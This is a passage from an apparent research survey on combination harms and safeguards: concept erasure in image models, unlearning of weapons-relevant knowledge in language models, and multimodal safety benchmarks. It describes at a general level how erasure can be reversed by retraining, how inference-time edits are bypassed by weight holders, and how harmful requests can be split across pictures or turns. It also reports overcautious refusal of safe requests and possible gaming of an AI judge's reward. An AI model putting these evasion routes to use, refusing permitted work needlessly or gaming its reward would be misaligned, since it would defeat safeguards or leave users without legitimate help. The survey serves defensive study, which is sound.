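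Erasure is the alternative for a model that already exists, and sexual content is among the most common targets of erasure research. Han and Li (2026) argue in *ForceForget* that methods strong enough to remove sexual content tend to damage ordinary pictures of people, because nudity and the human body are closely related. These methods also often remove the harmless parts of a prompt along with the sexual part. Methods designed for text prompts are less effective when the user supplies a starting picture.

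ForceForget trains the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each picture according to

reward = λ₁ × (safety score) + λ₂ × (alignment score),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. The safety score comes from a classifier that looks for sexual content. For the alignment score, a second model writes a caption for the picture, a filter deletes the sexual words, and CLIP measures how well the picture matches the remaining words. The score also rises if the picture resembles a clothed person. Without this term, the model could satisfy the classifier by drawing something arbitrary.

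Unlike COGFD's loss, this reward gives the model something to draw instead. Han and Li report that ForceForget removes sexual content effectively. They also report that it preserves harmless images better than existing methods and is more robust, both to adversarial prompts and in tests that start from an image.

Their main test of removal, however, runs a nudity detector on pictures generated from 4,703 prompts. The detector could flag an ordinary life drawing and miss sexually explicit conduct in which nobody is nude, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a model has lost the concept in the legal definition.

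Erasure is also unlikely to last once someone can retrain the weights. Creţu and colleagues added a concept to a model that had never seen it in training. They didn't test erased models, but restoring an erased concept should be no harder, because the model once learned it and may still hold traces of it.

### Which part can the model do without?

Unlike wine, sexual content may already be excluded from what a developer offers. Customers of a tool for illustrating schoolbooks don't want it to draw sexual scenes, so its developer can accept an edit that removes this ability along with the ability to produce some paintings of nudes.

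If a developer's policy already bans all sexual content, this isn't strictly a combination harm, because one of the two concepts is forbidden on its own. The developer can then block the combination by removing sexual content from the model, which existing methods at least attempt. The edit still has to preserve the model's ability to generate non-sexual pictures of children.

A service that offers sexual images of adults would have to remove the model's ability to depict children instead. It might accept worse images of playgrounds, but separating minors from adults would be harder. People don't suddenly look different at eighteen, and Creţu and colleagues' raters often disagreed about whether a picture showed a child at all. A model that has lost most of its ability to draw young children may still draw teenagers, or adults who look like teenagers. The safety of a model with no sexual content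 depends much less on judging age correctly.

This seems like a good reason to remove sexual content wherever the developer can do without it, even though the concept is harder to define. A company that wants to offer both sexual content and non-sexual content about minors could train two models, each leaving out one of the two. If it wants one model to handle both, it can't remove either and has to rely on edits to the combination or on checks outside the model.

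The severity of the harm matters too. A developer might reasonably accept worse pictures of playgrounds to prevent abuse images, but not to prevent pictures of underage drinking. Accepting that damage is only justified if the removal works, and in the glasses experiment removal damaged harmless concepts while providing rather little protection.

### Why developers can't simply test the result

A developer who tests this kind of safeguard by requesting the forbidden output could commit a crime each time the safeguard fails. Creţu and colleagues could not confirm that glasses are a good proxy because, as they note, generating sexualised depictions of minors is illegal in the countries where they work.

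The proxy could mislead in either direction. Glasses are a small addition to a face, whereas sexual conduct involves bodies and actions, so the real combination may be harder for a model to produce. But the models in the experiment were much smaller and less capable than commercial ones, which may produce both combinations easily.

The UK has begun to change its law to allow direct tests. The *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc* in the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers the security services and people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. The person who made the image must prove that the exception applies. A company might argue that its safety tests prevent crime, but it would be taking a considerable risk.

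In the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The House of Lords debated the proposed remedy later that month, and Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records an assurance that authorised testers would have to meet rigorous conditions.

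The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers. The defence would cover testing whether a technology can produce illegal material and investigating whether someone made or adapted the technology to do so. The power covers child abuse images, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, withdraw permission and make breaches a criminal offence.

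That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't authorise anyone by itself. The government must first make regulations that set out the defence, and as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have done so. Until it does, a British company that wants to run these tests is in much the same legal position as before.

The Act also creates a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the Act. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers. Under the testing defence, approved organisations could also possess such models to study them.

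Authorised testers could compare filtered and unfiltered models directly and check whether the results with glasses carry over to the real harm. Other researchers would then have better grounds for choosing a lawful proxy. They couldn't repeat the direct tests without authorisation, so they would have to rely on whatever aggregate results the testers published.

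## Dangerous knowledge assembled from ordinary facts in language models

The developer of an image generator can sometimes block a combination harm by removing one of the concepts involved, such as sexual content. Developers of language models rarely have that option with knowledge useful for weapons, because it overlaps with ordinary chemistry, biology and engineering. Removing these subjects would leave the model of little use to students, doctors or engineers. But a model that knows them may be able to work out a dangerous conclusion even if it can't recall any text that states it.

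Removing knowledge from a trained model is called machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) considers deleting all high school chemistry so that a model can't produce anything dangerous from it, and concludes that this would probably remove far too much. Most research therefore targets specialist material and tries to preserve the rest of the subject, but a model might still be able to infer the specialist material from what remains.

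### What WMDP asks

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and can look innocent. One is about what to conclude from the finding that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people.

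A model that guesses scores about 25%, so researchers usually treat a score near that as successful unlearning. For biology and cybersecurity, WMDP also provides a "forget" collection of hazardous texts and a "retain" collection of safe texts from the same field. Researchers mostly measure collateral damage with MMLU, a set of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to computer science.

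### Clamping features to a negative value

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested whether sparse autoencoders could remove the biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Their method resembles SAeUron, the image-model method described earlier:

1. Run the model on the hazardous texts and on Wikipedia articles, and record how often each feature is active.
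2. Discard any feature that is active too often on Wikipedia, for example on more than 1% of the text.
3. Rank the remaining features by how often they are active on the hazardous texts, and select the top 10 or 20.
4. While the model runs, set a selected feature to a fixed negative value, −c, wherever it is active. Elsewhere, leave it at zero.

Setting a feature to zero had almost no effect. One case study tested a feature that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, using the question about bats. The model still gave the correct answer with more than 99% probability when the feature was set to zero. Setting it to about −20 didn't make the model unsure, but made it give one particular wrong answer with more than 99% probability. The feature represents ordinary school biology, so this edit suppressed a benign part of the subject rather than a dangerous fact.

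Farrell and colleagues counted only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options. One model answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly in the usual order, but only 172 in every order, so some of its other correct answers may have been partly luck. This filter makes their scores hard to compare with later ones.

Clamping 10 to 20 features removed much of the tested knowledge, but it harmed performance on unrelated questions more than the leading alternative at the time, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU fine-tunes a model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards a random direction while its activations on other text stay the same. After RMU, one model chose option A for 62% of the questions, up from 25%, which looks more like disruption than a simple lack of biology knowledge.

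They also tested whether it mattered which feature was clamped. When a selected feature became active, they clamped a random one instead. This was much less effective than clamping the selected one in one model but just as effective in the other, where detecting the topic and disrupting the model may have been enough.

### From suppression to detection

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made the detection step more explicit. They found that features are rarely exactly zero, so a rule that acts on any positive value acts too often. When any of ten selected features exceeds a small threshold, their best version sets a different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500. In a small adversarial test, the edited model produced gibberish when asked about hazardous biology. Muhamed and colleagues proposed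 another conditional method, dynamic guardrails, in April 2025.

Edits of this kind leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, addressed this by building the suppression into the weights. They select features that are active more often and more strongly on the forget texts than on the retain texts, then fine-tune the model to minimise

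α × (activity of the selected features on forget texts)
+ β × (change in activations on retain texts)
+ γ × (change in activations on a few sentences chosen to keep the writing coherent).

On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP reduced the WMDP biology score from 68.29% to 30.93%, while accuracy on high school and college biology fell only from 76.81% to 74.13%. The fluency of the model's writing about biology fell more, from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, though it was even lower with RMU, at 0.56.

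Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, returned to leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their method, ARIA, records how often each feature is active during an answer, its highest value, and its highest value near the beginning. A simple classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is moving into a forbidden subject, and if so, the system replies "I don't know." A theorem in the paper bounds the average leakage by the classifier's miss rate and the average damage by its false-alarm rate. This follows almost directly from the design, because the system behaves exactly like the original model whenever the classifier doesn't intervene.

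The table shows scores before and after each edit. For comparison, it includes RMU and *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which redirects activations without a sparse autoencoder.

| Method | Model | WMDP subject | WMDP score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Gemma-2-2B | Biology | 58.60% → 31.50% | 57.10% → 58.34% |
| Conditional clamping (March 2025) | Gemma-2-2B | Biology | 58.60% → 27.18% | 57.10% → 53.52% |
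| CRISP (August 2025) | Gemma-2-2B | Biology | 55.26% → 29.67% | 46.30% → 46.33% |
| CRISP (August 2025) | Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 68.29% → 30.93% | 61.15% → 60.28% |
| CRISP (August 2025) | Llama-3.1-8B | Cybersecurity | 40.95% → 29.38% | 61.15% → 58.86% |
| Gated redirection (May 2026) | Zephyr-7B | Cybersecurity | 43.10% → 26.47% | 58.90% → 58.05% |
| ARIA (September 2026) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Cybersecurity | 32.81% → 0.00% | 36.04% → 35.54% |
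| ARIA (September 2026) | Gemma-3-1B | Cybersecurity | 32.21% → 0.00% | 35.89% → 34.53% |

The first two rows use only four MMLU subjects (history, geography, human ageing and computer science), which is why Gemma-2-2B starts with a higher score there than in the CRISP row. The low WMDP scores are also partly the result of deliberate tuning. *SAUL* (2026), for example, compares several unlearning methods after tuning them all to score close to 25%, so they differ only in how much they damage other knowledge.

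A model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 25%, so ARIA's score of zero shows that the system declined to answer. It isn't evidence that ARIA removed more knowledge than the others. Both models had also started only slightly above chance.

### Small targets in a large subject

Two recent papers help explain why features for specialist knowledge are hard to find. Both use TOFU, a test in which a model learns about fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them, so neither reports a WMDP score.

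Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, point out that a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so it favors features that explain much of their variation. Facts about one author explain very little of it. In one model, the three main directions of the background activations carried about 329 times as much energy (a measure of variation) as the three main directions left in the target activations after removing that background. An ordinary autoencoder's best features were only about 1.9 times as active on the target author as on other text. Zehavi and colleagues then trained an autoencoder to group rewordings of the same author's facts and separate them from everything else, which raised the ratio to 24.5.

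A larger dictionary can also help. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained autoencoders with 4,000 to 64,000 features and measured the ratio of an edit's damage to the model's knowledge of forgotten authors to its damage to knowledge of retained ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the ratio rose from 3.08 with the smallest dictionary to 6.06 with the largest. In GPT-2 Small, it fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03. Even with the largest dictionary, many of the features most relevant to the forgotten authors were also active for the retained ones.

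Hazardous chemistry is probably also a small part of a very large subject. Better autoencoders may isolate it more cleanly, but they would still isolate the specialist facts and not the general ones.

### What a low score leaves open

A WMDP question tests whether the model can pick out a specialist answer when asked for it. A wrong answer could mean that the model has lost the fact, that the edit has disrupted its handling of the topic, or that a detector has intervened. In all three cases, the wrong answer doesn't show whether the model retains enough other information to infer the fact.

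When CRISP keeps nearly all of a model's high school and college biology, that counts as a success in checks for collateral damage, and for most users it is one. But it also leaves in place most of the general knowledge from which someone might infer the deleted material. The better an edit preserves the subject, the more a developer needs to test separately whether the deleted material can still be inferred.

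Detectors have a related weakness, because they respond to text that resembles their training examples. Li and colleagues traced several of ARIA's false alarms to features for style. One feature responded to confident openings like "The correct answer is", which were common in the hazardous set but have little to do with cybersecurity. ARIA held up well when they reworded the WMDP questions, sampled many answers or fine-tuned the model further, but they were still testing for the same specialist answers rather than the ordinary facts behind them.

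Testing directly whether a model can infer a deleted conclusion requires a list of the facts that support it and a way to check which of those facts remain in the model. Publishing such a list for weapons would itself be dangerous, so researchers have used family trees instead.

### Deducing a deleted family relation

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what the model still knows. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts it has lost, and R a set of rules for deduction. Write Ω(K ∖ U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. The model has deeply unlearned fact k if

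k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R).

One example concerns a fictitious family. The fact to delete is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also stores two other facts, that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Under one of the rules, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Deleting only the fact about Camila's child is useless, because the other two facts and the rule still imply it.

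A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal prevents the deduction, with nothing in it that could have stayed. Here there are two: the target plus the fact about the husband, or the target plus the fact about the father. Wu and colleagues define recall as the share of such a set that the model has lost, using whichever set gives the highest value. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still knows. If these three facts were all the model knew, the results would be:

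| Facts removed | Is the target still deducible? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| Target and father | No | 100% | 100% |
| All three | No | 100% | 0% |

Real families offer more ways to infer a fact. If Wyatt had a brother whose mother was Camila, for example, the developer would have to break that connection too. In the full dataset, deeply unlearning a single fact can require removing more than ten others.

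That dataset contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules. Wu and colleagues taught it to four language models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. None of the methods achieved both 80% recall and 80% accuracy on average. The best result came from gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the target. With this method, Llama2-7b retained 77% of the other facts when recall reached 80%. Accuracy fell more for family relationships than for birthplaces and jobs.

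Even this overstates the methods' success, since by Wu and colleagues' definition the target is still deducible whenever recall is below 100%. However, they tested whether someone could deduce the target from the remaining facts, not whether the model would do so unprompted. Their models were also small, and three of the four methods worked better on the larger ones.

### Cutting the routes to a fact

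Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for a less destructive way to choose which facts to remove. Their method, DUMIC, first prompts the model to find chains of facts that lead to the target. It also reads possible links from the model's internal activations, because the model's answers don't include everything it has learned. A language model then discards chains that don't support the target. Finally, DUMIC chooses facts to remove so that every remaining chain is broken and the model's total confidence in the removed facts is as low as possible.

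Suppose the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley in Harry Potter are siblings. One chain of facts leads to it through their father, Arthur, and another through their mother, Molly. Suppose also that the model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father, 60% that he is Ginny's, 80% that Molly is Ron's mother and 70% that she is Ginny's. Removing the two facts about Ginny's parents breaks both chains with the lowest total confidence removed, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Removing all four facts would raise that total to 3.0 without breaking any more chains.

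Wang and colleagues tested this on two much larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. They chose 100 Harry Potter facts that each model knew and that had many supporting chains, and combined DUMIC with five existing unlearning methods. The table shows the results for one of these methods, gradient ascent. "Chains weakened" is the average loss of confidence in each chain's weakest fact. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. "Nearby facts" is the share of neighbouring facts for which the model's answer did not change.

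| Model | Facts removed | Chains weakened | Nearby facts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 79.9% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All supporting facts | 96.3% | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Cheapest cut | 92.6% | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 55.2% | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | All supporting facts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cheapest cut | 69.0% | 90.5% | 69.8% |

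On Gemma, removing every supporting fact made the model unusable, while the cut kept it usable and broke more chains than removing only the targets. On Qwen, the cut weakened nearly as many chains as removing every supporting fact, but it preserved only slightly more of the nearby facts.

Removing only the targets already badly damaged the supporting facts, which suggests the training was rather blunt. When Wang and colleagues used a lighter form of fine-tuning on Qwen, gradient ascent on the targets alone weakened the chains by only 10.9%, and three of the other four methods left the supporting facts stronger on average than before. With the cut added, gradient ascent weakened the chains by 78.9%.

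The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, it weakened 99% of the chains for 50 targets but only 73% for 200, averaged over the five unlearning methods. One likely reason is that the search missed more of the chains for the additional targets, so DUMIC couldn't cut them.

All five methods in these experiments retrain the weights, so the results don't show how well a sparse-autoencoder edit would break the same chains. In principle, a developer could use DUMIC to choose the facts and a feature-level edit to suppress them. The edit would need features much narrower than "biology", or even "natural selection".

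Family trees also have few rules, all of them known, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways chemical facts support each other. DUMIC's measure of how much a removal loses would be a poor guide in chemistry too, because a model's confidence in a fact isn't the same as the fact's value to users. Removing the link between Ginny and Arthur Weasley harms almost nobody, but in chemistry the removal with the smallest measured loss might take out something every student needs.

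### The dual-use argument and a reply

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue generally against relying on unlearning. They distinguish knowledge, such as a fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. Unlearning works best on specific, identifiable data, such as one person's private details. For a dangerous capability, there may be no such data to remove, because a model can rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

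They also argue that the same information can be appropriate for one user and dangerous for another. A security professional needs details of software vulnerabilities that a developer might not want to give to everyone, but deletion withholds those details from all users. They add that a model may need dangerous knowledge to avoid danger. If it no longer understands a type of vulnerability, it may fail to notice one in code it is writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to advertise the two cleaning products, for example, depended on knowing the danger.

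Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't be a complete solution, but they don't claim it is useless. They rely mainly on hypothetical examples to support their central point, that models can rebuild dangerous capabilities from benign knowledge. The family-tree experiments show that deleted facts often remain deducible, but deducing who someone's mother is takes only one or two steps. Dangerous work could require many more, and a model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 90% of the time would complete all of them only about 12% of the time. The protection from these compounding errors would shrink as models became better at reasoning.

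The best reply in defense of unlearning is that many specialist facts can't be deduced. A family relation follows logically from other relations, but much of experimental science consists of results that somebody had to obtain in a laboratory. If a dangerous project depends on a few such results, general knowledge can't replace them once they are deleted. Wang and colleagues were not answering Barez and colleagues, but their paper also shows that a developer can sometimes break the known routes to a deducible fact without destroying the model.

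Defenders can also accept the point about different users and treat unlearning as access control. A method like ARIA leaves the full model intact, so a company could switch the detector off for vetted researchers and leave it on for everyone else. Barez and colleagues themselves call for controls that depend on context. Such access control works only while the company keeps the weights private, and defenders who adopt it can no longer claim that any knowledge has been removed from the model.

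The reply is therefore strongest for harms that depend on a few rare facts, especially in biology and chemistry. It is weaker for cybersecurity, where Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs exploits by combining basic programming concepts. A developer can't delete those concepts from a model that people use to write software.

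## Parts that arrive separately, in image and text or in several requests

A user can piece together a deleted fact by asking for the supporting facts separately. One part of a harmful combination can be in a picture and another in a question about it. A user can also add the parts over several messages, or collect them in separate conversations and combine them afterwards.

A feature-level edit can in principle respond to a combination if both parts influence the same activations. But if the parts arrive in separate conversations, the model may never compute anything that depends on both, so the edit may not be able to respond to the combination.

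### A picture and a question

Vision-language models use a vision encoder to turn a picture into activations, which a language model processes along with the words. An edit to the encoder can respond only to the picture, while one to the language model's later layers can respond to the picture and the words together.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), by Siyin Wang and colleagues, introduced SIUO, a test for harms that arise when a harmless image is combined with harmless text. It covers nine areas of risk, and one of its cases concerns flying kites near power lines. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a field with power lines overhead and asks how to get a kite as high as possible. Advice to let out more string would be fine in most fields, but following it in this one could electrocute someone.

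The best answer is a warning. The model can give it only if it recognises the kite, the power lines and the danger of bringing them together, so erasing any of these concepts would make the answer worse. A useful edit would have to strengthen the model's response to the danger instead.

Good examples of this kind of harm are hard to find, even with a capable model to suggest candidates. Siyin Wang and colleagues wrote 167 cases by hand and produced another 102 with help from GPT-4o. They gave GPT-4o 2,000 photographs, and it wrote 1,019 questions and refused to write the rest. A check of the text alone removed 55, and people kept only 102 of the remaining 964.

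SIUO reports an effective rate as well as a safe rate, because a model that refused everything could score well on safety but not on effectiveness. GPT-4V, the best of the 15 models in the original study, gave safe answers to 53.29% of the handwritten cases, and the median for the other models was 23.65%. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use SIUO to test new training methods.

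### Judging the inputs separately and together

Many older safety tests for vision-language models didn't require a model to combine image and text. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple fine-tuning on text was enough to do well on several popular tests, because the question revealed the harm without the picture. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' safety behaviour can still depend on such shortcuts. It covers 61 types of case, including wrongly rejected requests, and each case requires the model to interpret the image and text together.

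Apple's benchmark *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) measures this most directly. It contains 8,187 pairs of a real photograph and a text. Three experts labelled the photograph alone, the text alone and the two together as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, so it deserves a helpful answer. Of the 27 possible combinations of labels, 17 occurred.

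These labels show why separate checks on the picture and the text don't work well. A system that blocks a request when either input is unsafe can never catch a harmful pair in which both are safe. It also blocks requests that deserve an answer, such as a question about when a historical event took place, paired with a photograph that shows violence.

The models had a similar problem even when they received both inputs. Palaskar and colleagues found that five models chose the correct label about 90% of the time when the photograph, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when only the combination was unsafe. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

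The best of 17 models reached an F1 score of 74.6% on the simpler task of separating unsafe pairs from all others. Both missed harms and false alarms lower an F1 score. The human annotators scored 91%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote helped decide the correct label. The newest models in the comparison, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so current models may do better.

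In 34% of the errors that Palaskar and colleagues analysed, the model judged the photograph and the text correctly on their own but misjudged the pair. Verdicts on pairs also followed those on the text more closely than those on the photograph. Telling models to assess the photograph, then the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 score on the three-label task from 45.8% to 54.4%, but changed the stronger models' scores by a point or less.

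A model that gives a wrong verdict may still have an internal signal for the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* found that such a signal can be readable without controlling refusal. If the pairs in VLSU produce one, an edit could try to make the model use it. Otherwise, developers would first have to train the model to recognise the combination.

### The cost of making a model more cautious

Making the model refuse more often in general is a simpler option. Palaskar and colleagues tested this with instructions that emphasised either harmlessness or helpfulness. The table shows the share of requests that two models refused.

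| Model | Emphasis | Safe requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5 | Harmlessness | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini-1.5 | Helpfulness | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5VL-32B | Harmlessness | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5VL-32B | Helpfulness | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

With the more cautious instruction, Gemini-1.5 refused most unsafe requests but also more than a third of the safe ones. The helpful instruction made Qwen refuse fewer unsafe requests and, oddly, more safe ones.

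These are instructions, not edits, but an edit that only made refusal more likely would probably have the same trade-off as Gemini. It would make the model refuse more often both when a kite is near power lines and when it is on an empty beach.

### Training a model to recognise the pair

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, tried to teach models when caution is appropriate. Their method has three stages.

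The first stage retrains the vision encoder so that pictures with the same level of risk have similar activations. Let zᵢ be the encoder's output for picture i, and P(i) the other pictures in the batch with the same risk label. Training minimises the sum, over all pictures i, of

−(1/|P(i)|) Σ log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ)],

where the outer sum runs over every p in P(i), the inner sum runs over all other pictures k in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar pictures from dissimilar ones. The loss falls when pictures with the same label move together and the others move apart.

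The second stage fine-tunes the whole model on safety questions and on requests to identify the potential harm in a picture. The third uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the request. To build this reward, GPT-4o scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness and chose a weight for each score. A harmless request gets a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, an explicitly dangerous one gets the reverse, and three other options fall in between.

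Wen and colleagues also tested the stages separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column shows results on MSSBench, which tests whether a model detects risks that depend on the scene in the picture.

| Training | SIUO: safe | SIUO: effective | MSSBench: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.78% | 92.17% | 36.53% |
| Encoder only | 33.33% | 94.44% | 37.87% |
| Fine-tuning only | 40.12% | 89.50% | 42.92% |
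| Encoder and fine-tuning | 48.79% | 88.62% | 43.09% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.88% | 94.61% | 50.50% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 61.91% | 92.26% | 51.18% |
| All three | 63.47% | 95.21% | 55.89% |

The encoder stage is the closest to a feature-level edit, and on its own it slightly lowered the safe rate on SIUO. This makes sense because the encoder doesn't receive the question, and the pictures in SIUO are harmless by design. Reinforcement learning alone produced most of the improvement. Adding the encoder stage to fine-tuning helped, but adding it to reinforcement learning raised the safe rate on SIUO by less than two points, which could easily be chance on such a small test.

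The full method also raised the safe rate of an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 14.37% to 55.42%, and its effective rate from 90.41% to 94.01%. A baseline that trained the same model on preferences for harmless answers raised the safe rate to only 32.28% and lowered the effective rate to 70.05%. Training that takes account of the request can thus avoid much of the usual loss of effectiveness. Still, more than a third of the answers from each of the two models trained with the full method were unsafe.

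The effective rate is only an indirect check for needless refusals, because SIUO consists of pairs that call for caution. Qwen also kept or improved its scores on five of six general benchmarks and lost 0.6 points on the sixth, a mathematics test. But an overcautious model would refuse few of the ordinary mathematics and picture questions in these benchmarks. A better test would use harmless versions of the unsafe pairs, such as the same kite question with no power lines in the photograph.

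GPT-4o scored the answers that shaped the reward and also judged the safety tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly rather than from safer behavior.

### Combining harmless pictures into a harmful one

Image generators that accept pictures as input raise a similar problem. A user can supply a photograph of a child and another of a wine bottle and ask the model to combine them in one scene, or supply just one of the photographs and ask the model to add the other subject.

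Zhang and colleagues tested both options with the harmful pairs in TwoHamsters. Each setting had 510 cases, ten for each of the 51 pairs. In the editing tests, they tried adding each part to a picture of the other. Step1x can't combine two pictures, so it has no fusion result.

| Model | Input | Both parts drawn | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate | Harmless combinations drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
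| GPT-image-2 | Text only | 87.75% | 15.95% | 4.22% | 98.19% |
| GPT-image-2 | Two pictures | 86.48% | 33.20% | 22.76% | 96.53% |
| GPT-image-2 | One picture, edited | 41.19% | 69.89% | 26.90% | 81.52% |
| Qwen-Image | Text only | 82.73% | 23.45% | 7.47% | 97.80% |
| Qwen-Image | Two pictures | 53.92% | 59.41% | 24.72% | 71.20% |
| Qwen-Image | One picture, edited | 41.41% | 70.99% | 29.94% | 73.60% |
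| Step1x | Text only | 85.71% | 18.76% | 5.22% | 97.80% |
| Step1x | One picture, edited | 47.61% | 65.92% | 28.42% | 74.60% |

The defence rates of about 70% for editing are less encouraging than they look, because most of the defence came from pictures with missing parts. For GPT-image-2, about 59 of the 70 percentage points are pictures missing at least one of the two parts, and only 11 are pictures that show both harmlessly.

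The conditional defence rate rose from 4–8% for text to 22–30% for fusion and editing, but this may not mean that the models became more careful. Zhang and colleagues instructed the language model that wrote the text prompts to describe an interaction between the two parts. A request to merge two pictures can leave the interaction open, so the generator may put the child and the bottle side by side.

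When editing existing pictures, GPT-image-2 drew both parts in 81.52% of harmless combinations but in only 41.19% of harmful ones. It is unclear from the published rates whether a safeguard prevented some of the harmful edits or the harmful pairs were harder to add to a picture.

Some concept-erasure methods can also miss concepts supplied as pictures. If the wine arrives as a photograph and the instruction says only "combine these", UCE has no word for wine to act on. SAeUron doesn't depend on the wording, so it could still detect the wine as the new image forms. But Zhang and colleagues tested erasure methods only with text prompts, so their results don't show which edits would work with image inputs.

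### The same target through different inputs

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared input types more systematically by keeping the intended result the same. They wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned each into four tasks: a text prompt, an edit to one picture, a combination of two pictures, and a series of edits over several turns. They also turned each of 1,226 descriptions of harmful text into three tasks, for a total of 6,802 cases.

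Three AI models judged the results, and their average severity scores correlated at 0.96 with those of human raters. The table shows the share of outputs the AI models judged harmful for the five systems that could attempt all four picture tasks.

| System | Text prompt | One picture edited | Two pictures combined | Edits over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
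| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that combining pictures and editing over several turns are especially risky. For GPT-5, both were riskier than a text prompt. For Gemini 2.5, combining pictures was no riskier than a text prompt, and the three open models produced fewer harmful outputs when combining pictures. Those models may be worse at combining pictures, and because UniSAFE has no equivalent of the conditional defence rate, a failure to carry out the request can look like safety.

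On UniSAFE, GPT-5 produced more harmful outputs from two combined pictures than from a text prompt, whereas GPT-image-2 produced fewer on TwoHamsters. The difference may come from how the benchmarks were built. Every UniSAFE case starts from an "unsafe trigger", the smallest concrete element that makes the request break a policy. A filter may detect this trigger in a text prompt but miss it when the request spreads it across two pictures. TwoHamsters cases have no such element, so a filter has much less to detect in their text prompts.

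The trigger also means that many UniSAFE cases aren't combination harms in the strict sense. The inputs may look innocent, but the target picture contains something objectionable on its own. An edit that suppressed that concept in the output could work however the user divided up the request. It would not work for a picture of a child with a bottle of wine, because each of those concepts is benign on its own.

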